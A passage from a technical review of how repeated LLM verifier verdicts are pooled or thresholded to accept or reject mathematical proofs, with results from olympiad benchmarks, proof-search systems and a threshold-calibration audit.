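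The benefit also depended on the model. Huang and colleagues found that, in a single check, weak and strong verifiers passed valid proofs at similar rates but differed widely in how often they caught flawed ones. With the progressive form, weaker models tended to gain more in balanced F1, but they also wrongly rejected more valid proofs.

### Errors that the human graders missed

Huang and colleagues checked by hand proofs from IMO-GradingBench that had full marks but that the progressive form had rejected. Their review covered four verifiers, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose results are described earlier.

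| Verifier | Proofs read | Imaginary error | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

For the three stronger verifiers, 42 of the 50 refutations named a real fault, and 27 of these faults were critical.

One of the critical errors is easy to confirm. The problem is to prove that, for infinitely many n, the number of perfect powers up to n divides n + 2024. The candidate proof, which human graders had given 7 points, includes the claim that, from some point on, no perfect powers lie strictly between consecutive squares. GPT-5-mini flagged the argument for this claim because it treats the length of an interval as an upper limit on how many whole numbers the interval contains, although even a very short interval can contain one. The claim is also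 false, because every cube that is not a square lies between two consecutive squares, as 27 lies between 25 and 36, and there are infinitely many such cubes.

In another case, GPT-5 found a gap similar to the one in the example with nine verdicts. The problem was to find all functions that satisfy an equation on the whole numbers. The candidate solution showed that the function's smallest positive zero must be 2 or 3, then assumed a regular pattern of zeros in each case without ruling out other patterns.

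The boundary between minor and critical errors is less clear. One candidate constructed two polynomials with a required property, and GPT-5-mini pointed out that an identity in the construction was false. Huang and colleagues called this a typo because changing one constant from −1 to 3 fixes the proof. But the polynomials as written do not satisfy the required equation, so a strict grader could reasonably agree with the verifier.

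These findings suggest that the benchmark overstates how often the verifier rejects valid proofs. Across all 1,000 solutions, GPT-5-mini with the progressive form rejected 15% of the proofs that graders had marked correct. If the 20 proofs in the review are typical, critical errors justified half of those rejections, and the false-reject rate on valid proofs is closer to 8%. If minor errors also count against a proof, the rate is closer to 3%.

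The correction is one-sided, however, because the team read only proofs that the rule had rejected and the graders had given full marks. The review could therefore only make the rule look better. Some accepted proofs with full marks may contain errors that both the graders and the verifier missed. Corrected labels would also make a single check look better, so the difference between the two rules could grow or shrink.

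The catch rate has a related weakness, because a benchmark counts the rejection of an invalid proof as correct even if the verifier rejected it for an imaginary reason. Nearly all the refutations in the Qwen sample were imaginary, so some of that model's successes on invalid proofs were probably luck. This does not matter if people use only the decision, but a solver that revises its proof in response to the refutation would try to fix the wrong thing.

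The reviewers may also have made mistakes. One proof concerned 120 students, who may love one another or themselves, and a function that takes any group to the set of students whom someone in the group loves. The proof defined a core group that the function maps to itself, and included the claim that each student in the core loves exactly one person. Qwen3-30B-A3B's objection was that nothing guarantees this. Huang and colleagues judged the proof correct and blamed the objection on a misunderstanding, but the objection seems sound. Suppose student 1 loves students 1 and 2, student 2 loves student 1, and nobody else loves anyone. Students 1 and 2 then form the core, and student 1 loves two people. The count of 18 imaginary errors out of 20 may therefore be slightly too high.

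Mahdavi and colleagues found unreliable labels in a different collection, the Open Proof Corpus. Its human graders had an estimated accuracy of 90.4%, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their labels on 87.7% of the test proofs. Because the two figures were so close, the researchers considered the test set unsuitable for evaluating strong verifiers.

The rule is safest with strong verifiers, whose refutations are usually real, but the benchmarks measure these models' accuracy least reliably. Huang and colleagues therefore left large models out of their experiments on the number of checks. With a verifier like Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rule sorts proofs better, as measured by balanced F1, but most of the valid proofs it rejects are rejected for errors that do not exist. Huang and colleagues' plain-language summary describes rejecting a proof when a verifier finds "a convincing mistake," but their procedure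 does not test whether a mistake is convincing. Other systems do check reported errors before counting them.

### The rule inside a problem solver

Because the labels were unreliable, Huang and colleagues also tested the rule by its effect on problem solving. A model wrote a solution, a verifier checked it, and the model revised and resubmitted it after a refutation. They ran this loop with Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and graded the final proofs by hand, out of 7 points each.

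| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution, no verifier | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| Twelve repeated checks | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Progressive form, four rounds | 6 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 22 |

The order of the totals fits the benchmark results, but the evidence is weak. The progressive form's lead over repeated checks comes from four points on the first problem and one on the third. On the fifth problem, both loops ended with a worse proof than the direct attempt. The table shows one result per method and problem, graded once by the team itself, so a luckier first draft or a more generous grader could change the order. The two loops also used roughly eight to ten times as many tokens as the direct attempt, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rule.

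The totals also don't show how few of the proofs were complete. If a proof must score all 7 points to count as valid, as on IMO-GradingBench, the progressive loop produced one valid proof in six and the loop with twelve repeated checks produced none.

A second test used twelve harder contest problems with known final answers, and the team ran each setting three times. Accuracy rose as the loop continued, and the progressive form reached good results with less computation. But the test measured accuracy by final answers, which can be correct even when the reasoning is invalid. The loop also turned some correct solutions into incorrect ones. A loop that replaces each draft with its revision can permanently lose a valid proof, whereas the Nemotron system keeps rejected proofs in a pool.

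Huang and Yang (2025) had already built a solver with a strict final check, described in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. A model writes a solution, improves it and submits it to a verifier, which lists critical errors, such as false statements or broken logic, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. An optional step removes items found not to be real problems. The model then revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline gives up on a solution if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing. It accepts one only if it passes all five final checks, so a single refutation at that stage prevents acceptance.

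The pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). When the evaluation project MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best one, the models scored between 21% and 38%. This large difference reflects the whole pipeline, including the revisions and repeated attempts, so it does not show how much the five-pass rule contributed.

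Huang and Yang report from experience, without having measured error rates, that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss, and that some of the gaps it reported were not real. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 at a temperature of 0.1, whereas Huang and colleagues used 1.0. Five passes at 0.1 are probably weaker evidence than five at 1.0, because the runs are more likely to repeat one another.

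Mahdavi and colleagues later tried the same verifier instructions with other models on the 429 proofs in VerProofBench. When GPT-OSS-120B judged each proof five times and the majority decided, 95% of the accepted proofs were valid, but the vote rejected 74% of the proofs that human graders had given 6 or 7 points. Requiring all five verdicts to be passes would have rejected at least as many. The instructions demand a rigorous justification for every step, so some of these rejections may only reflect a stricter standard than the graders used. A solver can still use such a verifier if it can add the missing detail and try again, but someone submitting a finished proof would usually get a rejection.

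### Whether splitting a proof helps

Huang and colleagues conclude that reading small pieces closely is better than reading the whole repeatedly. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a similar idea and found the opposite. In their method, GPT-OSS-120B divided a proof into steps and judged each step separately, with that step highlighted. The method accepted the proof only if every step passed. They compared this with ordinary whole-proof checks on VerProofBench, using a majority of five for both methods.

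Judging single steps instead of the whole proof raised precision, the share of accepted proofs that were valid, from 74% to 89%, but the share of valid proofs that passed fell from 79% to 36%. Together with the accuracy figures, these numbers imply that about 94 of the 429 proofs were valid. The whole-proof check wrongly accepted about 26 proofs and wrongly rejected 20, while the step-based method wrongly accepted 4 and wrongly rejected 60. Balanced F1 fell from about 0.85 to 0.53.

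Splitting a proof among several checks can work better or worse than repeating a check of the whole proof. The earlier example verifier has a detection rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 on whole proofs, so four independent repeated checks catch 76% of invalid proofs and reject 34% of valid ones. Suppose instead that each of the four checks covers one quarter of the proof, and that an invalid proof has a single flaw, which lies within one quarter. If the false-alarm rate on each quarter is still 0.1, the checks still reject 34% of valid proofs, and the check of the flawed quarter must find the flaw 67% of the time to match the repeated checks. If the false-alarm rate falls in proportion to length, the checks reject only about 10% of valid proofs, which makes splitting much more attractive.

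The two experiments differed in how much room they left for improvement. On VerProofBench, the ordinary check already caught about 92% of invalid proofs, so splitting could add at most eight percentage points, and it added about seven. On the IMO-GradingBench subset, GPT-5-mini's single check caught only two thirds of the invalid proofs, leaving far more errors for closer reading to find.

That does not explain why so many more valid proofs failed. The number of pieces may be one reason. The progressive form made at most seven checks in the main comparison, whereas a long proof can have dozens of steps. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per check, seven independent checks would reject 19% of valid proofs and thirty would reject 60%. However, Huang and colleagues found that the vertical form scored better as its chunks became smaller, so using more pieces is not always harmful.

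Mistakes by the human graders cannot explain the whole difference either. Even if half of the 60 false rejects had been justified, as in the hand review of GPT-5-mini, the step-based method would still have rejected 30 of the remaining 64 valid proofs.

The treatment of small faults is a more plausible explanation. Huang and colleagues tell the verifier to pass a chunk if its only problems are minor and easy to fix. VerProofBench counts a proof with 6 points as valid, although such a proof usually contains a slip. A verifier that judges the whole proof can weigh the slip against the rest, but one that judges only whether a single step is correct has good reason to answer no, which rejects the proof. Running both sets of instructions on the same proofs with the same verifier would show how much of the disagreement comes from this.

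## Pooling many verdicts into one score

Pooling distinguishes a proof that one of nine verifier runs refuted from one that all nine refuted, while the first-refutation rule rejects both. A majority vote counts the refutations, a mean of graded scores also reflects how serious the reported errors are, and a weighted score counts verifiers more heavily if they are right more often.

Suppose three proofs of the same problem each receive nine verdicts on Moshkov and colleagues' scale, where 1 means a complete proof, 0.5 means minor errors and 0 means fatal errors. Any verdict below 1 counts as a refutation.

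| Proof | Scores of 1 | Scores of 0.5 | Scores of 0 | Mean | Majority vote | First refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | accept | reject |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.72 | reject | reject |
| C | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | accept | reject |

The first-refutation rule rejects all three proofs without ranking them. The mean ranks A first, which helps if a contest gives partial credit and the system has to submit something. It also ranks B above C, which makes sense when choosing a proof to repair, because all the faults reported in B are minor, while three runs found a fatal error in C. A majority vote would accept C and reject B.

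The order of B and C depends on the value assigned to a minor error. If that value were 0.25 instead of 0.5, B's mean would fall to 0.58, below C's. Averaging graded scores therefore requires a judgment about how much worse a fatal error is than a minor one.

Ranking rejected proofs can add many points. On a development set of 30 olympiad problems, the Nemotron ensemble accepted a proof for 25, and a jury of three models from other developers gave those proofs 167 points. For the other five problems, the system submitted the proof with the best mean score despite its refutations. These five proofs earned another 21 of a possible 35 points. The same fallback added between 17 and 28 points for systems that used only one of the three models.

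### Why choosing is easier than deciding

Majority voting made almost no difference when Huang and colleagues used it to accept or reject single proofs. Pooled scores can still help choose among several proofs, because this requires no cutoff, only that the valid proof score higher than the others.

The earlier example verifier refutes 30% of invalid candidates and 10% of valid ones, and a majority of nine verdicts accepts 90% of invalid candidates. Suppose the verifier instead checks one valid and one invalid candidate, and the one with fewer refutations is chosen, with ties broken at random. This picks the valid candidate 60% of the time with one verdict each, and 86% of the time with nine independent verdicts each. Both candidates usually receive fewer than five of nine possible refutations, so a majority vote usually accepts both, but the invalid one still tends to receive more.

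Picking out a valid candidate is harder in a larger pool of candidates, because each additional invalid one might receive few refutations by luck. If only one of 16 candidates is valid, a single verdict on each leads to the right choice only 8% of the time, and nine verdicts on each raise that to 37%. A search that produces hundreds of proofs therefore needs many verdicts on each to rank them well.

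### Scores in a proof search

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that combines pooling with a strict stopping rule. For each problem, the model writes 64 proofs and checks each proof 64 times, giving 4,096 verdicts before any revision. Each verdict contains a summary of the issues found and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

The system then selects the 64 proofs with the highest mean scores and pairs each with eight of its critiques. It picks the critiques at random but gives priority to those that report a problem. The model writes one revised proof from each pair, so each round adds 512 proofs to the pool. The search runs for up to 16 rounds and stops earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks.

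A proof with 62 full scores and two refutations cannot end this search, but its high mean makes it a good starting point for revision, and the model can use the two refutations to find what to fix. Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. They judged five of the six IMO 2025 problems completely solved and awarded 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the mean-score ranking contributed.

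The scores reflect how Shao and colleagues trained the verifier. If experts had given a proof the score s and the verifier predicted s′, the reward included the factor 1 − |s′ − s|. Calling a fatally flawed proof complete earned nothing, and giving it 0.5 earned half the reward. When the verifier is unsure whether a proof deserves 0 or 1, predicting the likelier score earns at least as much on average as predicting 0.5. A middle score should therefore usually mean that the verifier found a minor fault.

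Shao and colleagues also used majority votes to measure progress. On their own set of 91 problems, they judged each proof by a majority of eight verdicts from the final verifier, and DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. But they had trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs that versions of this verifier would score highly. Some of its lead may come from that training rather than better mathematics, and more votes from the same verifier would not correct for this.

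Moshkov and colleagues read proofs with conflicting scores and found that the lowest score often pointed to a substantial gap that the mean obscured. They therefore tested a ranking that put proofs with the fewest scores of zero first and used the mean only to break ties. The test covered 51 problems for which the system had not accepted a proof in the first round.

After one round of revision, the new ranking had led to accepted proofs for 22 problems, compared with 18 for the ordinary mean. It fell behind in the next round, and after ten rounds both had reached 44. The system's own verifier decided which proofs to accept, so the test does not show whether the two rankings produced equally sound proofs. The results suggest that a search with enough rounds can recover from an imperfect ranking.

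### The final ranking at the 2026 olympiad

During the search, the Nemotron system's verdicts have to help with revision. At the end, the system only has to choose which proof to submit, so Moshkov and colleagues used different instructions for that stage. The judge lists the milestones that a complete solution must reach, then gives the proof a whole-number score from 0 to 7, as olympiad graders do.

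There are up to three finalists, one for each version of the model that writes proofs. Each of the three versions judges every finalist 16 times, so each finalist gets 48 scores. The system submits the proof with the highest mean score and breaks ties in favor of the shorter proof. A mean suits this purpose because the contest awards partial credit. If the scores are accurate, the proof with the highest mean should earn the most points.

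The system scored 30 of 42 points, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The search verifier's mean scores, scaled to the same range, had implied a total of about 32. An outside jury of models, which graded the proofs after the contest, also gave about 32. Both overrated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot, since random error would not explain why both made the same mistake.

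They did not test the 48-score ranking separately from the rest of the system. The ranking could affect the result only when a problem had more than one finalist. If the search accepted no proof for a problem, the best-ranked proof in the pool became the sole finalist and went forward regardless of its 48 scores.

### Choosing among 200 answers

Many problems have a final answer that a program can compare, which makes selection easier to measure. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and judge every solution repeatedly as correct or incorrect. The method returns the solution with the highest mean score unless others come within 0.05 of it. In that case, the model compares all these solutions in pairs, and the method returns the one that wins the most comparisons.

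The alternative was self-consistency, which returns the most common final answer.

| Benchmark | One solution | Most common of 200 answers | Selection by repeated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

*Number of problems answered correctly.*

On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. Voting on the answers returned 1, but choosing the solution with the highest mean verifier score would have returned 601. The correct solution had a mean score of 0.98, the best-scoring wrong answer reached 0.76, and none of the 124 scored more than 0.36.

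Zhao and colleagues sampled 50 verdicts per solution in their main runs, so a mean of 0.98 corresponds to 49 passes and one refutation. Rejecting at the first refutation would have failed here too, because it would have discarded the only correct solution along with the other 199.

Selection also improved as the pool of solutions grew, even on problems for which the pool already contained a correct answer, and even though the verifier had more wrong solutions to exclude. Zhao and colleagues explain that correct solutions vary in quality, and that a larger pool is more likely to contain one rigorous enough for the verifier to recognize. The biggest gains came from increasing both the number of solutions and the number of verdicts on each.

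Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and the AIME result is based on 15 problems. The method also does not improve results for every model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) tested it on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, with 100 solutions per problem. On the MATH500 benchmark, it was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 78.0% for taking the first solution and 83.0% for taking the most common answer. Repeated checks can pick out a rare correct solution only if the verifier scores it higher than the wrong ones.

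### How many verdicts a ranking needs

Proofs have no final answers to count. For each of 60 problems, Mahdavi and colleagues took eight proofs by OpenAI's o4-mini and selected the one with the highest mean score. Accuracy rose with the number of verdicts per proof but levelled off at around 32.

They also compared pass-or-reject verdicts with scores from 0 to 7. The finer scale was not consistently better at finding a correct proof, but humans gave higher scores to the proofs it chose, which suggests that it helps to pick the best of several flawed attempts. This fits the example of the three rejected proofs, where the grades separated B from C. The evidence is limited because one of the two test sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

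The researchers also tested tournaments of pairwise comparisons. In a full tournament, every proof is compared with every other, and the system chooses the one with the most wins. Whether this or averaging 32 verdicts worked better depended on the model and the test set. A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons, since each one eliminates a proof, but it is less accurate than a full tournament.

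Mahdavi and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches, using a knockout to reduce the pool and then repeated verdicts to choose among the survivors. The number of model calls for 256 proofs shows the saving:

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 32,640 |
| Judge every proof 32 times | 8,192 |
| Knockout to 16 proofs, then judge each 32 times | 752 |
| Knockout to a single winner | 255 |

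With these settings, GPT-OSS-120B selected a correct proof of one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad half the time. A smaller-scale version that used only comparisons never selected a correct proof. The combined method also did much better than voting on final answers, and it answered every AIME 2025 problem correctly in all eight runs.

### The instructions behind the verdicts

No pooling rule can make up for giving the verifier the wrong standard. Mahdavi and colleagues compared three sets of instructions on 204 proofs from recent competitions, taking a majority of five verdicts each time. Under the general instructions, the verifier had to check each step. Under the moderate ones, it had to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points. Under the strict ones, which came from Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline, it had to require a rigorous justification of every step.

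| Instructions | GPT-OSS-120B: valid share of accepted | GPT-OSS-120B: valid proofs accepted | Qwen3-30B-A3B: valid share of accepted | Qwen3-30B-A3B: valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 42% | 95% | 18% | over 99% |
| Moderate | 46% | 99% | 23% | over 99% |
| Strict | 94% | 45% | 58% | 87% |

The pooling rule is the same in every row, so the differences come from the instructions. For GPT-OSS-120B, changing from moderate to strict instructions more than doubled the share of accepted proofs that were valid, but the system then rejected more than half of the valid proofs. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost far fewer valid proofs under the same change. A cutoff that works well with one model and one set of instructions may therefore work badly with another.

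Training can reduce this sensitivity. After Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on proofs with human labels, the model accepted about 95% of valid proofs under either moderate or strict instructions, and about half of the proofs it accepted were valid. But on problems with known final answers, its acceptances were hardly more reliable than before. The researchers suspect the model mainly learned to recognize badly presented proofs, such as those with missing justifications, rather than to check the mathematics better.

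They also tried having the model compare the verdicts and choose the best one instead of counting them, because often at least one verdict had identified a mistake that the others missed. For GPT-OSS-120B with moderate instructions, this raised the valid share of accepted proofs from 46% to 54% but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 99% to 91%. Lowering the refutation threshold shifts both figures in the same directions, but with this method a single refutation is not enough to reject a proof. The method did not improve results when the task was to choose among several proofs.

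### Combining different verifiers

Verdicts can come from different models or from checks that look for different things. *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) used verifiers that each examine one aspect of a solution, such as its logic or its calculations. The verifiers also use different models and methods, from a direct yes-or-no answer to a step-by-step check. Each verifier casts one vote, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

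With 16 candidates per question, this method beat voting on the final answer in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were largest for some of the weaker models. On programming problems, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. For GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, the method did no better than tie for first place on any of the four benchmarks.

A weakness of equal voting is that it counts approvals from verifiers that had nothing to check. In one of Lifshitz and colleagues' examples, five verifiers examined an incorrect solution and three found the error. One of the two approvals came from a verifier that checked only unit conversions, and the problem had none. Its approval was no evidence that the solution was correct, but it still cancelled one of the refutations.

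Equal weights can also dilute a good verifier's judgment with that of poor ones. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of different models, the result generally did not beat the best model alone. The exception was a small model trained on proofs from the same source as the test set. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues averaged the scores of ten highly ranked scoring models, they chose a correct answer on 75.4% of MATH500 problems, less than the 78.0% from taking the first answer without verification.

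### Estimating weights without many labels

The natural remedy is to weight each verifier by its reliability. Measuring reliability directly requires many candidates already known to be correct or incorrect, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues' *Weaver* method estimates it mainly from how often the verifiers agree with each other.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose that half the candidates are valid, that the verifiers err independently, and that each is equally accurate on valid and invalid candidates. Two verifiers with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

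ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = ½ + ½(2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Suppose that verifiers A and B agree on 74% of candidates, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If their accuracies are a, b and c, the formula gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.48, (2a − 1)(2c − 1) = 0.16 and (2b − 1)(2c − 1) = 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64. So A is right 90% of the time, which means B is right 80% of the time and C 60%. This calculation needs no labels, but it assumes that half the candidates are valid.

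The same agreement rates would arise if the verifiers were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, so the method has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance.

These accuracies determine the weights. A verdict from A changes the odds by a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1), one from B by a factor of 4 and one from C by a factor of 1.5. If A passes a candidate while B and C refute it, the odds that it is valid are 9/(4 × 1.5), or 1.5 to 1. The candidate is probably valid, although both a majority vote and the first-refutation rule would reject it.

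*Weaver* estimates each verifier's accuracy separately on valid and invalid candidates, instead of assuming the two are equal. It uses a small labelled sample to estimate the share of valid candidates and to set the cutoffs that turn each verifier's scores into passes and refutations. It also discards verifiers that pass almost everything or almost nothing, unless nearly all the candidates are valid or nearly all are invalid. Then it searches for the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement between each pair of verifiers.

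Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this with 33 openly available verifiers of up to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question from MATH500, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU College (college-level subjects) and MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU, with more reasoning and up to ten answer options per question). *Weaver* chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average, while choosing the most common answer was correct 72.2% of the time. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of questions, so no method of choosing among them could have scored higher than that.

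*Weaver* gained between 2.4 and 10.1 percentage points over equal-weight averages of the same verifiers, with the largest gain on GPQA Diamond. In a separate comparison, discarding verifiers with extreme pass rates also helped, raising average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% and accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 52.0% to 72.7%.

*Weaver* needed labels, but only for a small share of the data. It averaged 84.5% with 1% of the data labeled and 87.5% with 5%, and labeling more brought no improvement. It also had trouble on AIMO 2024, a harder olympiad-style set, because so few of the candidates were correct. All these tasks have final answers that a program can check. Weights may also help with proofs, but these experiments don't test that.

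### When another verdict adds information

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that combining up to 15 different verifiers improved accuracy by as much as 8.5% over the best single verifier, whereas sampling more scores from each verifier brought only modest gains. Each added verifier helped less as the number grew, because the verifiers tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions.

A pooled score can fail to improve on a single verdict. GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 flawed olympiad proofs, and the problem remained when Mahdavi and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts. If a verifier overlooks the same gap in most runs, a majority vote will usually miss it too.

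Some of these repeated mistakes may come from superficial cues. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a trivial rule for the test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. It accepts a proof only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a row of three hyphens. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used the hyphens to separate sections. A verifier that relied on such cues would give nearly the same verdict in every run, so averaging 64 verdicts would be little better than using one.

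## Setting how many refutations should reject

The best value of r, the number of refutations needed to reject a candidate, depends on how often the verifier misses real errors and how often it reports false ones. Both rates change with the model, its instructions and the kind of problem, so a developer has to measure them.

### Measuring every threshold at once

The measurement takes one batch of labelled candidates and a second batch to check the result.

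1. Collect candidates already known to be valid or invalid, similar to those the verifier will judge later.
2. Run the verifier n times on each candidate and count the refutations.
3. For every r from 1 to n, calculate the catch rate and the false-reject rate, and plot one against the other.
4. Decide which mistake to limit, and how often it may happen.
5. Choose the r that makes the other mistake least often within that limit.
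6. Test this r on labelled candidates that played no part in the choice.

The same verdicts can be reused for every value of r, so comparing all n thresholds requires no more verdicts than testing one. A few unusual proofs can determine which threshold looks best on a small batch, so the test on new candidates checks whether the result was luck.

Nie and colleagues followed this procedure with gpt-oss-120b. They ran the verifier 16 times on each of 100 valid solutions to Putnam competition problems and looked for a threshold that they could be 90% confident would reject at most 5% of valid solutions. A threshold with a true false-reject rate of exactly 5% would reject two or fewer of 100 valid solutions about 12% of the time, and one or none about 4% of the time. To keep the chance of accepting such a threshold below 10%, they could allow only one rejection rather than five.

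No threshold passed, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions received a refutation in all 16 runs, so even r = 16 rejected too many. The only permitted rule was to accept everything. With the limit raised to 10%, the calculation allowed five rejections and gave r = 15. On new problems, this threshold rejected 1 of 50 valid solutions and caught 17 of 58 invalid ones, or 29%. When the team instead picked the threshold on the test solutions, the catch rate under the same limit was about 45%. Part of that difference comes from the safety margin, and part from choosing the threshold after seeing the results.

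A small batch can't show that a threshold meets a strict limit on rejecting valid solutions. With fewer than 45 valid solutions, even rejecting none of them would not establish a 5% limit with 90% confidence. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from labelled data and accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates when setting the decision threshold.

The labelled candidates also have to resemble the later ones. *SCOPE* (2026), which sets thresholds for judges that compare pairs of answers, proves its error limit only for calibration and test cases that are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would make no statistical difference. This could be a problem in the Putnam experiment, where the valid test solutions were official ones and language models wrote the invalid ones. If the verifier objects to brief official solutions more often than to long model-written proofs,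 a threshold set on the official solutions will be too lenient for the model-written proofs.

### The audit of the Nemotron system

The Nemotron system accepted a proof during its search only if all 16 verdicts gave it a full score (r = 1). To see how other thresholds would have performed, Moshkov and colleagues audited 300 proofs from a run on their 30 development problems. These were the 25 proofs the system had accepted and 275 it had not, sampled across the range of verifier scores.

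Eight of the 16 verdicts on each proof came from a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra trained further by reinforcement learning (RL), and eight from a version fine-tuned on written examples of proofs and proof checks (SFT). For comparison, the general-release model (GA) also judged every proof eight times. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored each proof to label it valid or invalid. If the three scores differed by more than two points, there was a second round of grading. The jury's score was the lowest of the three, and only proofs that scored 7 counted as valid.

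The published error rates imply that 123 of the proofs were valid and 177 invalid, which gives the counts in the last two columns.

| Panel | Passes required | r | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL and SFT (used in the competition) | 16 of 16 | 1 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 23 | 2 |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 3 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 50 | 30 |
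| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 5 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 85 | 45 |
| SFT alone | 8 of 8 | 1 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 38 | 8 |
| RL alone | 8 of 8 | 1 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 44 | 22 |
| GA alone | 8 of 8 | 1 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 95 | 56 |

Lowering the required number of passes from 16 to 14 would have admitted 27 more valid proofs and 28 more invalid ones. Lowering it again to 12 would have added 35 valid proofs and only 15 invalid ones. Proofs with three or four refutations were therefore valid more often than proofs with one or two. If the verdicts were independent, each additional refutation would make a proof less likely to be valid.

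This may well be chance, because the 300 proofs answer only 30 problems, and several bad proofs of one problem may contain the same well-hidden error. Moshkov and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole problems when they calculated their 95% intervals. The intervals for the false-accept rate are wide, running from 6.5% to 27.9% for 14 passes and from 10.5% to 42.3% for 12. The jump from unanimity to 14 passes is clearer, because the interval for unanimity ends at 2.7%.

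The choice of verifier mattered as much as the choice of r. The GA model at r = 1 made roughly the same mistakes as the competition panel at r = 5, so a first-refutation rule is not strict if the verifier seldom refutes. Adding the GA model's eight verdicts to the competition panel would have removed two accepted proofs, both valid.

The error rates in the table are useful for comparing rules but don't describe the system's normal workload, because Moshkov and colleagues deliberately included many difficult, high-scoring proofs. They also included every accepted proof but only a sample of the rejected ones. A larger sample would have lowered the competition rule's false-accept rate and raised its false-reject rate without changing any of its decisions. The sample size doesn't affect the figure of 23 valid proofs out of 25 accepted, but the jury's grading does. At the olympiad itself, a jury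 of models gave too much credit to two proofs that official graders awarded one point each, so more than two of the 25 accepted proofs could be invalid.

### Why a proof search can afford unanimity

Moshkov and colleagues chose a rule that rejects four out of five valid proofs because accepting an invalid proof ends the search on that problem, whereas a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision.

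In the audit, unanimity made 2 false accepts and 100 false rejects, while the rule of 12 passes made 45 and 38. Unanimity makes 43 fewer false accepts but 62 more false rejects, so it is the better of the two if a false accept does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false reject. The rule of 14 passes is never the best of the three, at any ratio. A false accept can lose most of the seven points for a problem, while a false reject mainly uses computing time, so the ratio is probably well above 1.4, and unanimity was a sensible choice.

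The delay can be measured in candidates and verdicts. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a system that keeps generating candidates until one passes t checks in a row. If a candidate has probability s of passing them all, the system needs 1/s candidates on average and, if it always completes all t checks, t/s verdicts. The verifier in the earlier example refutes 30% of invalid candidates and 10% of valid ones. If 10% of candidates are valid, 7.5% pass nine checks, so the system generates about 13 candidates and collects 120 verdicts for each one it accepts. Allowing one refutation reduces this to about four candidates and 35 verdicts, but only 31% of the accepted candidates are valid instead of 52%.

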